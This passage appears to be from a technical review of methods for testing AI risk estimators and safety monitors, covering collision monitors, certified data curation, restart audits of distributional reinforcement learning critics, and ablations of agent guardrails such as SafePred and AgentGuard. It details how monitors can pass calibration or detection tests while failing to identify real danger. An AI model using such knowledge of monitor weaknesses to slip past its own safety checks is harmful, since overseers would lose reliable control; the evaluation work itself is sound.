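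The monitors also depend on what the planner detects. Between 11% and 21% of the planned collisions on real driving involved an object that the planner had not detected. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe plans, RiskMonitor-T caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others on all four planners.

Xiong and colleagues did not test calibration, but they suggest adjusting the probabilities as a next step. The adjustment is probably needed, because the monitors were trained on data with a higher share of collisions than the original recordings. Increasing the share of collisions is a sensible way to learn from rare events, but it tends to distort the probabilities.

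### Choosing which cases to label

In the worked example, a tester had to label 10,000 decisions to find 100 dangerous ones. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes directing this effort to cases where failures matter most. Its protocol, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), divides the data into slices, such as night scenes or pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles. Engineers use a language model to generate candidate slices, then review them and give each a weight. Easily computed signals then assign frames to slices; for example, a frame with many dark pixels counts as a night scene.

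A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices. A frame with a small pedestrian (0.15) close to a vehicle (0.23) scores 0.38. The tester examines the frames with the highest scores.

Hüger tried this on a pedestrian detector by selecting 200 of 1,000 camera frames. Of the 200 highest-scoring frames, 98.5% revealed a critical failure, compared with 34.0% of a random sample and 35.0% of a sample chosen by simple rules.

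The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because a frame counts as a critical failure only if the detector missed at least one pedestrian and the frame belongs to at least one slice. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belong to no slice, so a random sample would have averaged only 36.6% even if the detector had missed a pedestrian in every frame. The actual random sample scored 34.0%, which is close to that.

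The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the high-risk frames (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%). One likely reason is that three of the six slices rely on the detector's own output. If it detects nobody in a frame, it can't report a small pedestrian, a crowd or a person near a vehicle, so the frames where it fails completely may get a low score. Hüger acknowledges that these tags may share the detector's failures. He used them only to select frames and counted the misses using the dataset's separate annotations.

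The method is still useful for finding failures to repair, but neither 98.5% nor 87.3% estimates how often the detector fails on the road. To estimate a rate from an uneven sample, the tester has to know how likely each case was to enter it and give less weight to the cases that were more likely to. Suppose the tester draws 150 frames at random from the 366 that belong to a slice and 50 from the other 634, and finds failures in 120 and 10 of them. The raw failure rate is 130/200, or 65%. The failure rates within the two groups are 80% and 20%, so the estimate for all 1,000 frames is

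0.366 × 80% + 0.634 × 20% ≈ 42%

This correction is impossible for the 200 highest-scoring frames, because the other 800 could not have been selected. Hüger suggests adding random controls and quotas for each slice in future work.

RISC also requires the tester to say which slices have too few cases. The 1,000 frames included only two night scenes, and both were in the high-risk sample. Even if the detector had found everyone in both, the failure rate at night could have been as high as 78%, based on the calculation behind the rule of three.

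### What 200 labels can guarantee

A random sample held out from training can support a guarantee as well as an estimate. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use one to check the training data of robots that learn by imitating recorded episodes. Some of these episodes are unsafe, meaning that they exceed the cost limit. A risk estimator, trained only on judgments about which of two short clips is safer, scores each episode. Haroon and Fleming want to keep the episodes it scores as safest and to know how many of those are actually unsafe.

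The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 200 episodes at random from the whole collection and label each as over or within the cost limit.
2. Take the 15% of all episodes with the best safety scores, and use the labels that fall among them to test whether more than 25% are unsafe.
3. If the test rules this out at the 10% significance level, relax the threshold to include more episodes and test again. Stop at the first failure and keep the last selection that passed.
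4. If the very first test fails, issue no certificate.

About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes will fall in the top 15%. If a quarter of the episodes in that top 15% were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe ones just under 10% of the time. The selection therefore passes the first test if four or fewer of the 30 are unsafe.

The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of episodes are unsafe. This guarantee holds however good or bad the risk estimator is. With a poor estimator, the procedure refuses to certify, because the episodes the estimator rates safest include too many unsafe ones. At these settings, the procedure issued a certificate on 4 of 15 benchmark tasks.

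In the worked table's terms, the certificate limits the share of dangerous cases among those without an alarm. It does not limit the miss rate, so an estimator could miss many dangerous cases in a large collection and still pass. It could also pass while rejecting most of the safe cases.

The 10% limits the chance that a draw produces a wrong certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw 2,000 times for each of their settings. On a task called Ant, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of the draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. The guarantee still held, because wrong certificates were rare among all draws. Haroon and Fleming recommend reporting how often the procedure would issue a certificate, and show how to estimate this from the same 200 labels.

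The certificate covers only the training data, so someone has to run the trained policy to learn whether it is safe. The trained policies stayed within their cost limits on 12 of the 15 tasks, including many where the data had not been certified. On the Swimmer task, the procedure did not certify the selected episodes. Only 14.5% of them were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9, against a limit of 20.

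Haroon and Fleming also tried using the 200 labels to train a filter directly. This kept the policy within its limit on 11 tasks, nearly as many, but left no labels for checking the filter. A developer with a small labelling budget faces the same choice, because a label used to train an estimator cannot also provide independent evidence about it.

### Sampling the states that a network calls safe

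A tester with a simulator can generate cases instead of collecting them, as control engineers do for reachability functions. For each state of a vehicle, such a function takes the smallest distance to a collision that the vehicle would reach under the best possible control and subtracts the distance that counts as a collision. If the result is zero or negative, a collision within the time horizon is unavoidable.

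Calculating the function exactly on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, and three cars need nine (two coordinates and a heading each). *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) therefore trains a neural network to approximate the function. The network also provides a controller that steers away from danger. However, the network can wrongly give a positive value to a state from which the car will crash.

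Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, propose a way to remove such states. They sample N states that the network considers safe and simulate the controller from each one. If any simulation ends in a collision, they raise the threshold to the highest value that the network gave to a state that crashed, then draw a new sample above it. They stop when a whole sample contains no collisions. The number of states per sample must satisfy

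N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

where ε is the largest acceptable share of unsafe states and β is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. With ε at one in 1,000 and β at 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. Most of these simulations buy the extreme confidence. For the same ε at 95% confidence, the rule of three would require only about 3,000.

In the three-car problem, the procedure removed 26% of the states that the network had classified as safe. A further test of a million of the remaining states found five that were unsafe, a rate well below the guaranteed limit.

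Drawing new samples until one is clean gives the network several chances to pass by luck. This hardly matters with a β of 10⁻¹⁶ and the three or four rounds that Lin and Bansal usually needed. But an auditor who worked at 95% confidence and allowed four attempts could have nearly a 20% chance of approving an unacceptable estimator.

Insisting on a sample without a single collision can also throw away many safe states because of a few errors. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore allow some failures. If k of N sampled states are unsafe, the guarantee holds for any ε that satisfies

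P(at most k failures in N trials, each with probability ε) ≤ β

The rule of three comes from this equation with k = 0. In the three-car problem, accepting 99.974% safety instead of 99.999% increased the verified share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81. On a harder task, landing a rocket while avoiding no-go zones, no part of the original network's safe set reached 99.99% safety. After retraining the network on simulated outcomes, the researchers could verify a share of 0.19.

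These guarantees refer to the share of sampled states that are unsafe, so they may not reflect the risk to a real car, which does not visit all states equally often. In one of Lin and Bansal's examples, which used a deliberately undertrained network, the errors clustered around a single heading. A car that often drove in that direction would encounter these errors far more often than the overall share suggests.

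The simulator also has to match the vehicle. Lin and Bansal's examples leave out worst-case disturbances such as wind, which they plan to address in future work. The guarantee no longer holds after an update to the network or the controller, unless the tester draws a new sample. The same applies to Haroon and Fleming's certificate, which covers one fixed collection of episodes and requires a uniform random draw from it. The certificate would be invalid if the person who chose the 200 episodes had preferred clear and easy ones, even though the calculation would look the same.

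### Where the labels come from

All of these methods assume that the labels are correct, and labelling errors matter more when danger is rare. Suppose that the labellers of the 10,000 decisions recognise every real danger but wrongly mark 1% of the safe decisions as dangerous. They add 99 false dangers to the 100 real ones. If these mistakes are unrelated to the estimator's alarms, the estimator appears to catch about 61 of 199 dangers, and its measured recall falls from 60% to 31%.

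Errors shared by the labellers and the estimator instead raise the measured recall. If the labellers also overlook 20 of the 40 dangers that the estimator missed, perhaps because a parked van hides each pedestrian from the camera, those 20 count as safe. The measured recall rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%. Labellers are less likely to overlook these dangers if they can use a second camera angle or watch what happened next.

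Automatic rules avoid fatigue and inconsistency, but they may measure something slightly different from danger. Xiong and colleagues' 1.0-metre rule would count a car that passes a parked vehicle at 0.9 metres as a collision. It also compares the planned path with the recorded movements of other road users, who were reacting to the car's actual path. It may therefore record a collision with a pedestrian who would have stepped back from the planned path. Haroon and Fleming took their labels from the benchmark's own cost function so that labelling errors would not affect the results, but they acknowledge that they have not tested the method with human labellers. Their yes-or-no label also treats an episode with a cost of 26, just over the limit of 25, the same as one with a cost of 200.

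A learned judge, such as a language model that reads the record of an agent's actions or a model that predicts their consequences, can label far more cases than people can. Wang and colleagues require such an evaluator to be independent of the system it tests, and they also require the situations it simulates to cover the conditions in which the system will operate. They point out that a model can retain everything it needs to predict reward while losing a detail that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. For example, a judge built on such a model could accurately predict whether a delivery van's parcel will arrive but fail to detect a child beside the van.

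The judge is therefore another risk estimator, and it needs its own test on cases labelled by people. Checking only the cases it classifies as dangerous would measure its precision but not its misses. The tester also has to check cases the judge classifies as safe, but a small random sample of those will contain few real dangers. One solution is to check more of the cases where the judge and the estimator disagree, and to correct for the uneven sampling as in the example with the 1,000 frames. People also have to label some cases where the two agree, because both may have missed the same danger.

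## Checking risk estimates against repeated simulated outcomes

Each label in a test set records a single outcome. If an estimator gives a 20% chance of a collision at a kerb and the robot passes safely, that one trip is very weak evidence of whether the estimate was right. A tester can group the decision with others rated at 20%, but this checks only whether the estimates are right on average across the group. To check the estimate for one situation, the tester has to see that situation play out many times. This can't be done on a street, but it can be done in a simulator that can save its state and restart from it.

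*Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, 2026) used restarts to test agents that predict how much their returns could vary. The agents play simple video games, so "risk" here means the risk of a low score rather than of injury.

### Predicting a distribution of returns

An ordinary critic predicts the average return that will follow an action. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the whole probability distribution of the return. Suppose the delivery robot can wait behind a parked van or squeeze past it, and the critic describes the return from each action by four equally likely values:

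| Action | Worst quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Best quarter | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its average return squeezes past. A cautious agent can instead compare each action's conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean return over the worst outcomes. At the 25% level, which covers the worst quarter of outcomes, CVaR is 4 for waiting and 0 for squeezing past, so the cautious agent waits.

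Prasad tested three established algorithms. QR-DQN represents a distribution as in the table, but with 51 values. C51 fixes 51 possible returns in advance and learns a probability for each. IQN learns a function that gives the return at any chosen quantile.

Researchers use such distributions to explain an agent's behavior, choose cautious actions and monitor safety, for example in autonomous driving. But there were already reasons to doubt the distributions. The algorithms improve play even when the agent uses only the mean, so good play does not require the rest of the distribution to be accurate. The spread of the predicted values also mixes randomness in the environment with uncertainty in the network's estimates.

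### The excess Wasserstein gap

Prasad looks for states where the predicted distributions could change a cautious agent's choice. The measure is called the excess Wasserstein gap:

Δ = W₁ − |μ₁ − μ₂|

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean returns of the two actions, and W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the actions' return distributions. When both distributions consist of the same number of equally likely values, W₁ is the average absolute difference between the values paired in sorted order. For the robot, W₁ is (4 + 0 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The means differ by 0.5, so the gap is 2.

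If the four values for squeezing past were 5, 6, 7 and 8, W₁ would be 1.5. The means would also differ by 1.5, so the gap would be zero. Squeezing past would then be at least as good as waiting at every quantile, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance, so no amount of caution would justify waiting.

Prasad shows that the gap is zero exactly when one action dominates the other in this way. A positive gap means each action is better in some part of the distribution, so the critic is predicting a trade-off. The gap equals twice the smaller of the two advantages. In the table, waiting is better only in the worst quarter, by 4. This contributes 4/4 = 1 to the average difference, so the gap is 2.

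The gap measures relative risk, so errors that affect both actions equally don't change it. If the critic missed a pedestrian and set every value in the table 5 too high, the gap would still be 2.

*Value Flows* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare predicted distributions with the true one. In its example, the algorithm C51 predicted a noisy distribution with several peaks, while CODAC predicted a single peak. The Wasserstein distance measures overall fit, whereas Prasad's gap identifies the predictions most likely to affect a decision.

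### How the audit works

The games were Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. They contain some randomness: enemies appear at random, for instance, and the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action. Prasad trained five QR-DQN agents, three C51 agents and three IQN agents on each game, or 33 in total, and audited each one in four steps:

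1. Let the agent play until it has visited 2,000 different states. Rank these by the predicted gap between the two actions with the highest predicted means.
2. Choose 49 states, seven from each of seven bands of the ranking. The top two bands cover the 2% of states with the largest predicted gaps.
3. For each of the two actions, restart the game from the chosen state 2,000 times. Force the action, then let the agent play on to the end of the game or for 1,000 steps.
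4. Calculate the gap between the two sets of actual returns and compare it with the prediction.

The audit confirms a trade-off if the measured gap is larger than chance would produce. Prasad estimates the gap due to chance by splitting the returns of a single action into random halves and measuring the gap between them, 200 times per state. The audit refutes a predicted gap if it exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the gaps measured when the returns are repeatedly resampled.

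A refuted prediction is therefore too large, but a smaller trade-off may still exist. Prasad's supplement reports that in one test environment, the audit confirmed all 93 states with the largest trade-offs and also refuted four of them, which contradicts the supplement's claim that no state can be both confirmed and refuted. The audit has no verdict for predictions that are too small.

Testing each of the 245 QR-DQN states per game at the 5% level would confirm about 12 trade-offs by chance even if none existed. Prasad therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results to 10%. It sorts the p-values of all m tests and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than k × 0.10/m. The k tests with the smallest p-values then count as positive.

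The agent sees only the screen, and identical screens can come from different game states. The audit therefore saves copies of the game from up to 16 visits to each screen, and separately reports results for the screens where the hidden differences mattered little. The agents' results on those screens were similar or worse.

### Two faults that produced wrong audits

Prasad's first two attempts gave convincing but wrong results. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator. Every restart from the same copy then replayed the same future, so the returns seemed deterministic and all the predicted risk looked false. Prasad noticed the fault because a game with random enemies should not have been so predictable. Giving each restarted copy a new random seed fixes the problem.

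The second fault was underestimating sampling noise. Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, and W₁ adds up absolute differences, which cannot cancel out, so the measured gap is positive even where there is no trade-off. In one Breakout state with highly variable returns, 200 restarts per action gave an average false gap of about 0.07, and one in 20 false gaps exceeded 0.22. Prasad had counted every gap above 0.05 as real and so confirmed two thirds of the predictions, although all of those gaps were noise. Increasing the restarts to 2,000 reduces the noise by a factor of about 3.2 (√10) but does not remove it, so the audit still needs the comparison with random halves.

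The first fault made every prediction look false, and the second made most of them look true. Anyone who tests a risk estimator by restarting a simulator could make either mistake.

### A control with known risks

A positive control is a case where the tester knows the effect exists, so a sound test should find it. Prasad built one called RiskyGrid, a corridor of ten steps. At each step the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or a gamble that gives 0.5 plus or minus a stake, with equal probability. The stake varies from 0 to 2, and the agent can see it. Both choices have the same mean, so whenever the stake is above zero they differ only in risk, and by a known amount.

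The audit confirmed 143 of 147 states, and the other four had a stake of zero. The QR-DQN agents' predicted gaps correlated with the measured gaps at 0.92. In a second version with smaller stakes, the audit confirmed all ten states with a stake of 0.05 and wrongly confirmed one of the ten states with a stake of zero.

The control shows that the audit can detect real trade-offs and that QR-DQN can learn them, at least when the risk is visible and comes from a single coin toss. In the games, risk depends on how enemies and objects move over many steps. The games' returns were also noisy, so the audit could typically detect only gaps above about 0.07. Its success in the control with a stake of 0.05 therefore does not mean it would succeed with that stake in the games.

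The second version also shows a weakness that matters for safety. With a stake of 0.4, the mean gap was 0.165 in the agents' predictions and 0.350 when measured, so the agents understated the trade-off by about half. The audit still confirmed all of these states because its confirmation test uses only what happens in the game, not the size of the prediction.

### What the audit found in the games

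The table shows the share of each algorithm's largest predictions (the top 2% of the ranking) that the audit refuted.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The audit refuted between 5% and 20% of the predictions lower in the ranking. After correction for multiple tests, it did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states.

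The clearest errors were in Breakout states where the player had already lost the ball and could not get it back. All 2,000 restarts gave exactly the same return, but the agents predicted gaps of up to 0.44, which is wrong even without a statistical test. These states made up 20% of the top QR-DQN predictions in Breakout.

Agents with higher scores did not make more accurate predictions. Across the 33 agents, the rank correlation between final score and the share of refuted predictions was −0.07. For three QR-DQN agents in Breakout, the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4 between 500,000 and 3 million training steps, while the refuted share barely moved, from 81% to 83%. With only 33 agents, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3, so a moderate relationship is possible. But a buyer could not have used the score to pick an agent with trustworthy risk estimates.

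In *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) found a similar separation in simulated robot control. Their critic predicted the distribution of returns more accurately than its competitors on three of four tasks, but their agent's return was only about the same as the competitors'.

Prasad traces the false predictions to training, in which the network learns from its own changing predictions. Safety critics are trained the same way. Agents that differed only in their random starting point rarely predicted trade-offs in the same states. For a typical top prediction by one QR-DQN agent, the other four predicted a gap only 3.8% as large. Ranking the states by predicted gap then selects the largest errors, much as a policy that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost selects underestimates.

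### How much the refutation rate shows

The refutation rates look less striking because the audit refuted randomly shuffled predictions about as often as real ones. Prasad shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its 49 states, so that they contained no information about their new states, and repeated the tests. The audit refuted an average of 81% of the largest shuffled predictions over 1,000 shuffles, compared with 79% of the largest real ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

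The agents therefore placed their largest predictions no better or worse than at random. The refutation rate falls steadily down the ranking, but it falls similarly when the predictions are shuffled, because the audit can't refute a prediction too small to distinguish from noise. The decline is therefore weak evidence for Prasad's claim that the agents' most confident predictions are the least true.

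The comparison also can't show how well the agents would find risk where it exists. If a game has almost no trade-offs, a large prediction is wrong wherever it occurs, so shuffling changes little. The correlation between predicted and measured gaps has the same problem. It was close to zero for QR-DQN in all three games, but it would be close to zero for any estimator if the measured gaps were mostly noise. The 79% is good evidence that these agents predict large trade-offs in games with few or none, but poor evidence about games with many.

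The test itself may partly explain why no trade-offs were confirmed. With 200 random splits, the usual formula cannot give a p-value below 1/201, or about 0.005. For 245 states, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the k-th smallest p-value is k × 0.10/245, which reaches 1/201 only when k is at least 13. Up to 12 states per game could therefore have had the lowest possible p-value without being confirmed as trade-offs.

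The published results fit this calculation. If the correction covers one agent's 49 states at a time, the minimum is three, and 12 of the 15 QR-DQN agents have no confirmed states while the other three have exactly three each. If there were no trade-offs and the states were independent, about one agent in 500 would reach three, so some of those nine trade-offs may be real. More random splits would help settle the question, and anyone can try this without running the games again because Prasad has released the raw returns.

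Prasad also audited two QR-DQN agents that other developers had trained on full Atari games. In Breakout, the audit refuted all 14 of the agent's top predictions. In Seaquest, the predictions were so small that the audit could refute only two of 14. Both agents had trained without the randomness that the audit added to the games, so Prasad treats the result as a consistency check rather than a replication.

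### Following the risk advice

A false prediction matters most if it leads to a worse decision. Prasad therefore took the top-ranked states where the two actions had clearly different CVaRs in the restarts, and checked how often the agent correctly predicted which action was safer. The baseline is an agent that ignores risk and picks the action with the higher mean. The table uses CVaR at the 10% level.

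| Algorithm | Breakout: CVaR advice / mean | Seaquest: CVaR advice / mean | Asterix: CVaR advice / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81% / 44% | 34% / 63% | 52% / 48% |
| C51 | 65% / 71% | 28% / 56% | 36% / 57% |
| IQN | 79% / 42% | 51% / 49% | 47% / 73% |

In Breakout, QR-DQN's risk estimates were clearly useful. Following them gave a CVaR that was on average 0.20 worse than the best choice, compared with 1.36 worse when ignoring risk. In Seaquest the estimates were misleading, and following them was 0.65 worse than the best choice, compared with 0.30 worse when ignoring risk. Prasad found no rule for predicting whether the estimates would be useful or misleading.

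The QR-DQN percentages come from only 27 to 35 states per game. At the 10% level, the evidence that QR-DQN's Seaquest advice was worse than a coin toss is weak (p = 0.045), especially since Prasad compared several algorithms and games. The evidence is much stronger at the 25% level (p = 0.0008).

The Breakout result is hard to reconcile with Prasad's conclusion that the networks are "uninformative" about risk. If the game has no trade-offs, the safer action in each of these states is also better on average. The advice may then have helped because the predicted worst outcomes were more accurate than the predicted means. Either way, the distribution contained useful information that the excess gap did not measure.

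### Passing a calibration test by predicting nothing

Developers can often repair a badly calibrated estimator, such as the one in the previous section that understated every risk tenfold, by rescaling its output. Prasad tried a more flexible version called isotonic regression. He used some of the audited states to find the rule that best converts predicted gaps into measured ones, requiring only that the result never decreases as the prediction increases. He then applied the rule to the remaining states.

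This worked well on the two RiskyGrid environments, where the corrected predictions still identified 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs and the audit refuted few or none of them. In the games, the correction also reduced the refuted share, for example from 82% to 23% in Breakout. But it did so by shrinking the largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and the corrected predictions no longer identified any trade-offs.

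An estimator can become calibrated in this way without becoming useful, like the earlier one that gave every decision the same 3.9% risk. If the risk scores are unrelated to which decisions are dangerous, the best correction gives every decision the same risk. A tester should therefore check how much the estimates still vary after calibration, and whether that variation matches real differences in danger.

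This diagnosis is only partly justified for the games. If they contain almost no trade-offs, even a perfect estimator would predict none. The test shows that the original predictions were wrong and that rescaling them could not reveal where the real risks were, but it can't show that the network would miss risks in a game with more of them.

Other fixes did not solve the problem either. For agents trained to maximise CVaR, 88% to 98% of top predictions were still refuted. Averaging five QR-DQN networks lowered the share from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Training the network directly on the measured returns roughly halved its error in new states but did not reduce the share of refuted gaps in those states. The gap is a small difference between two predictions, so both predictions can become more accurate without the gap becoming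 reliable.

### From games to robots

Prasad is the study's only author, and no other group appears to have published a replication. The study covers small games and does not test robots or safety critics. It provides enough detail and data for others to check it, and the audits of the small games cost less than $9 in computing time.

The closest parallel in simulated robot control is *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026), which tests predictions of progress towards a goal instead of risk. Its critics were very good at identifying whether a goal was one the robot would later reach or an unrelated one, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. They were much worse at ranking possible actions in a given state, which is what they would be used for. In a simple maze, the rank correlation with a reference ordering was 0.41 for one such critic and 0.23 for another, compared with 0.90 for a critic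 trained to predict value.

The researchers then restored the simulator to the same state for each critic and carried out the action that critic chose. The differences in return were small, and in two harder mazes with simulated walking robots, no critic did reliably better than picking an action at random. This may be partly because each critic chose only one action before the same policy took over.

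*Mulligan* (2026) warns of the same problem on a real robot that learns to insert a marker. A critic can get a better AUROC by distinguishing easy situations from hard ones, without helping the robot choose between actions. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) evaluates a safety critic separately from the walking robot's performance, based on how it ranks states by whether an unsafe event follows within two seconds. This evaluation is useful for deciding when to raise an alarm, but it does not test whether the critic can identify which action would prevent the event. Restarts can test this by comparing different actions from the same state.

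In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found the opposite fault to the one Prasad diagnosed. Singh used simulated recordings of one four-legged robot on flat ground to test a neural network that predicts the robot's movements and estimates its own uncertainty. Over 100 steps, the estimated uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so it was good at identifying the worst predictions. But it was badly calibrated. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, when about 68% should have. Rescaling the estimate partly corrected this.

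This result is also a reason not to run a restart audit inside a learned simulator. Two thousand restarts would precisely measure what the simulator predicts, which may differ from what the robot would do. Using the real robot would avoid this problem but take far too long. One of Prasad's audits needs 49 × 2 × 2,000 = 196,000 restarts, or 68 days of continuous operation at 30 seconds each. Testers also cannot restore a street to exactly the same state for each restart. Prasad suggests concentrating the available trials on states where the model predicts clearly different risks. That would save trials, but testers would learn little about dangers that the model predicts to be equal or fails to predict.

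To check a safety critic, a tester could adapt the method to measure absolute risk. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that safety critics typically learn substitute values that do not match the actual probability of staying safe. Suppose the delivery robot's critic estimates a 10% risk of a collision if the robot drives on past the parked van. The tester restarts a simulator at that point 2,000 times, lets the robot drive on, and counts 400 collisions. The true risk in the simulator is then about 20%, give or take 2 percentage points, so the critic's estimate is about half the true risk. If the critic discounts later collisions, the tester has to discount the simulated ones in the same way before comparing.

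Rare dangers are also harder to assess. If the risk of a collision were 0.5%, 2,000 restarts would produce about ten collisions, enough for a rough estimate. But Haußmann and Kandemir prove that a distribution made of M equally likely values cannot represent a nonzero probability smaller than 1/M. With QR-DQN's 51 values, the critic could rate the risk only as zero or as about 2% or more.

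## Removing, replacing and corrupting the safety component

A restart audit can show that a critic underestimates the risk of a collision by half, but not how many collisions the critic prevents. To measure this, a tester can change the safety component, keep the rest of the agent the same, and rerun the whole agent on the same tasks.

### What each change can show

Take robot B from the harm-rate example. It meets a dangerous situation on 1 trip in 100, its risk estimator misses 5% of these situations, and harm occurs anyway after 10% of correct alarms. Suppose also that the estimator raises an alarm in 20% of all situations, dangerous or not. A tester runs the robot in a simulator with four different estimators:

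| Estimator | Miss rate | Harms per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 |
| Random alarms in 20% of situations | 80% | 8.2 |
| The robot's own | 5% | 1.45 |
| Perfect | 0% | 1.0 |

Removing the estimator leads to 8.55 more harms per 1,000 trips. Replacing it with random alarms at the same rate shows that the interruptions alone prevent 1.8 of these harms, while preventing the other 6.75 depends on the estimator's information about danger. Even a perfect estimator would prevent only 0.45 more harms, so the developer should work on the brakes.

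These runs also give the miss rate, which the harm rate alone could not:

m = (H_own − H_perfect) / (H_none − H_perfect) = (1.45 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 5%

A perfect estimator is possible only where the tester knows the truth, for example in a simulator that records the position of every pedestrian. The calculation also assumes that the robot meets the same dangers whichever estimator it has, which is often false because a robot that brakes for one pedestrian reaches the next crossing later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that use software tools, argues that if blocking an action changes what the agent observes later, scores on fixed cases and logs from runs without the component may not determine how the agent and component would perform together. The tester therefore has to run the agent again with the component, rather than only mark the actions in an old log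 that it would have blocked.

Some components also give the agent an explanation or advice. A tester can corrupt this output to see whether the agent uses its content. The tester can also keep the component and change the policy, to see whether the result holds for another agent or after an update.

### Two removal tests

A drop in safety after removal shows that the component contributed to safety, but the component may still have been inaccurate. If robot B's estimator merely raised alarms at random in 95% of situations, removing it would still increase the harms from 1.45 to 10.

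Removing an accurate estimator may change nothing if a laser scanner would stop the robot anyway. If the policy was trained with the component in place, the drop in performance after removing it partly measures how much the policy has come to depend on it, as with Gadipudi and colleagues' robots.

*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this last problem by retraining. It uses a learned video simulator to train robot arms to complete tasks without touching obstacles. A small network called the safety head estimates the probability of contact at each of the next eight steps, and training penalises movements with high estimates. The paper compares a policy trained with the safety head to one trained without it on a single task, moving a bowl onto a plate. The policy trained with the head completed the task without a collision in 48% of runs, compared with 38% for the other policy.

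Most of the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs per policy. The difference would then be 24 safe successes against 19, which could easily be due to chance. A run must also finish the task to count as a safe success, so the drop may partly reflect unfinished tasks.

Another experiment on the same task shows that this score can vary widely even when the head's accuracy does not. The weight on the safety penalty starts at a value the developers choose and adjusts during training. With starting weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, safe success was 38%, 58%, 48% and 26%, respectively, although the safety head was equally accurate each time. With a starting weight of 0.1, the policy did no better than the one trained without the head.

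*SafeDojo* also reports a direct test of the head on data excluded from its training. The AUROC was 0.97 for the group of tasks that includes the bowl task, and 0.91 to 0.95 for the other three groups. This is much better evidence about the head's accuracy than the ten-point drop, which mainly reflects how well the training method uses the head's estimates.

Chen and colleagues tested versions of their guardrail, SafePred, with parts removed. SafePred predicts an action's short-term and long-term consequences, and guides the agent on the risk of the next step and on the overall plan. Every part appears essential in their published comparison. The full system completed 34% of tasks within the safety policies, while the reduced versions completed 16% to 23%.

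However, the 34% covers all 100 tasks in the benchmark, and Chen and colleagues ran the reduced versions only on the 44 tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. They report the full system's results on the other 56 tasks separately, so subtraction gives its results on the same 44:

| Version | Complied with the policies | Complied and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
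| Full system | 44 | 11 |
| No plan guidance | 41 | 9 |
| No risk guidance | 44 | 7 |
| No short-term prediction | 42 | 8 |
| No long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |
| No guardrail | 41 | 10 |

The gap shrinks to between one and four completed tasks. Without long-term prediction, the guardrail did no better than no guardrail, which fits Chen and colleagues' argument that long-term prediction matters most. But the full system completed only one more task and complied on three more. A language model judged both compliance and completion on this benchmark, and a few errors could explain differences this small.

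Chen and colleagues also replaced the language model that makes the predictions. With six different models, compliance across all 100 tasks ranged from 92% to 99%, compared with 87% without the guardrail. Task completion ranged from 19% to 38%, compared with 22% without the guardrail, so the choice of model determined whether the guardrail raised or lowered task completion. In a separate test on labelled actions, SafePred had an accuracy of 90.6% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. They do not report its miss rate, which cannot be calculated from the removal test.

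Both removal tests compare averages, which can hide cases where the component did harm. *AgentGuard* (2026) compares a coding agent with and without a guardrail case by case. Three reviewers judged how the guardrail affected each of 300 executions. It prevented an abnormal action in 129 of them, but in seven it led to an abnormal action that the unguarded agent did not take. In 55 executions, the agent also left harmless work undone. The net improvement alone would hide the seven harmful cases, which are probably the most useful ones to examine. Agents often behave differently from one run to the next, so the guardrail may not have caused some of the changes in either direction.

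### Random alarms and ideal detectors

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compares random alarms with real monitors that predict when a simulated robot arm will fail at its task. After an alarm, the arm stops, resets and tries again. The study measures the average effort per completed task, with one reset as the unit, and does not measure injuries.

The monitors beat random alarms raised at the same rate in only 5 of 15 comparisons, and they did not beat leaving the robot alone in any of the 15. Yet they passed 61 of 75 checks based on conventional measures of detection and timing.

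A deliberately inverted decoy monitor also beat random alarms, so passing this test does not prove that a monitor recognises failures. Timing may explain the result. Under this measure, stopping a good attempt early wastes less effort than stopping it late, so a monitor can benefit from the timing of its alarms even if it stops the wrong attempts. A fairer control would match the timing of the alarms as well as their number.

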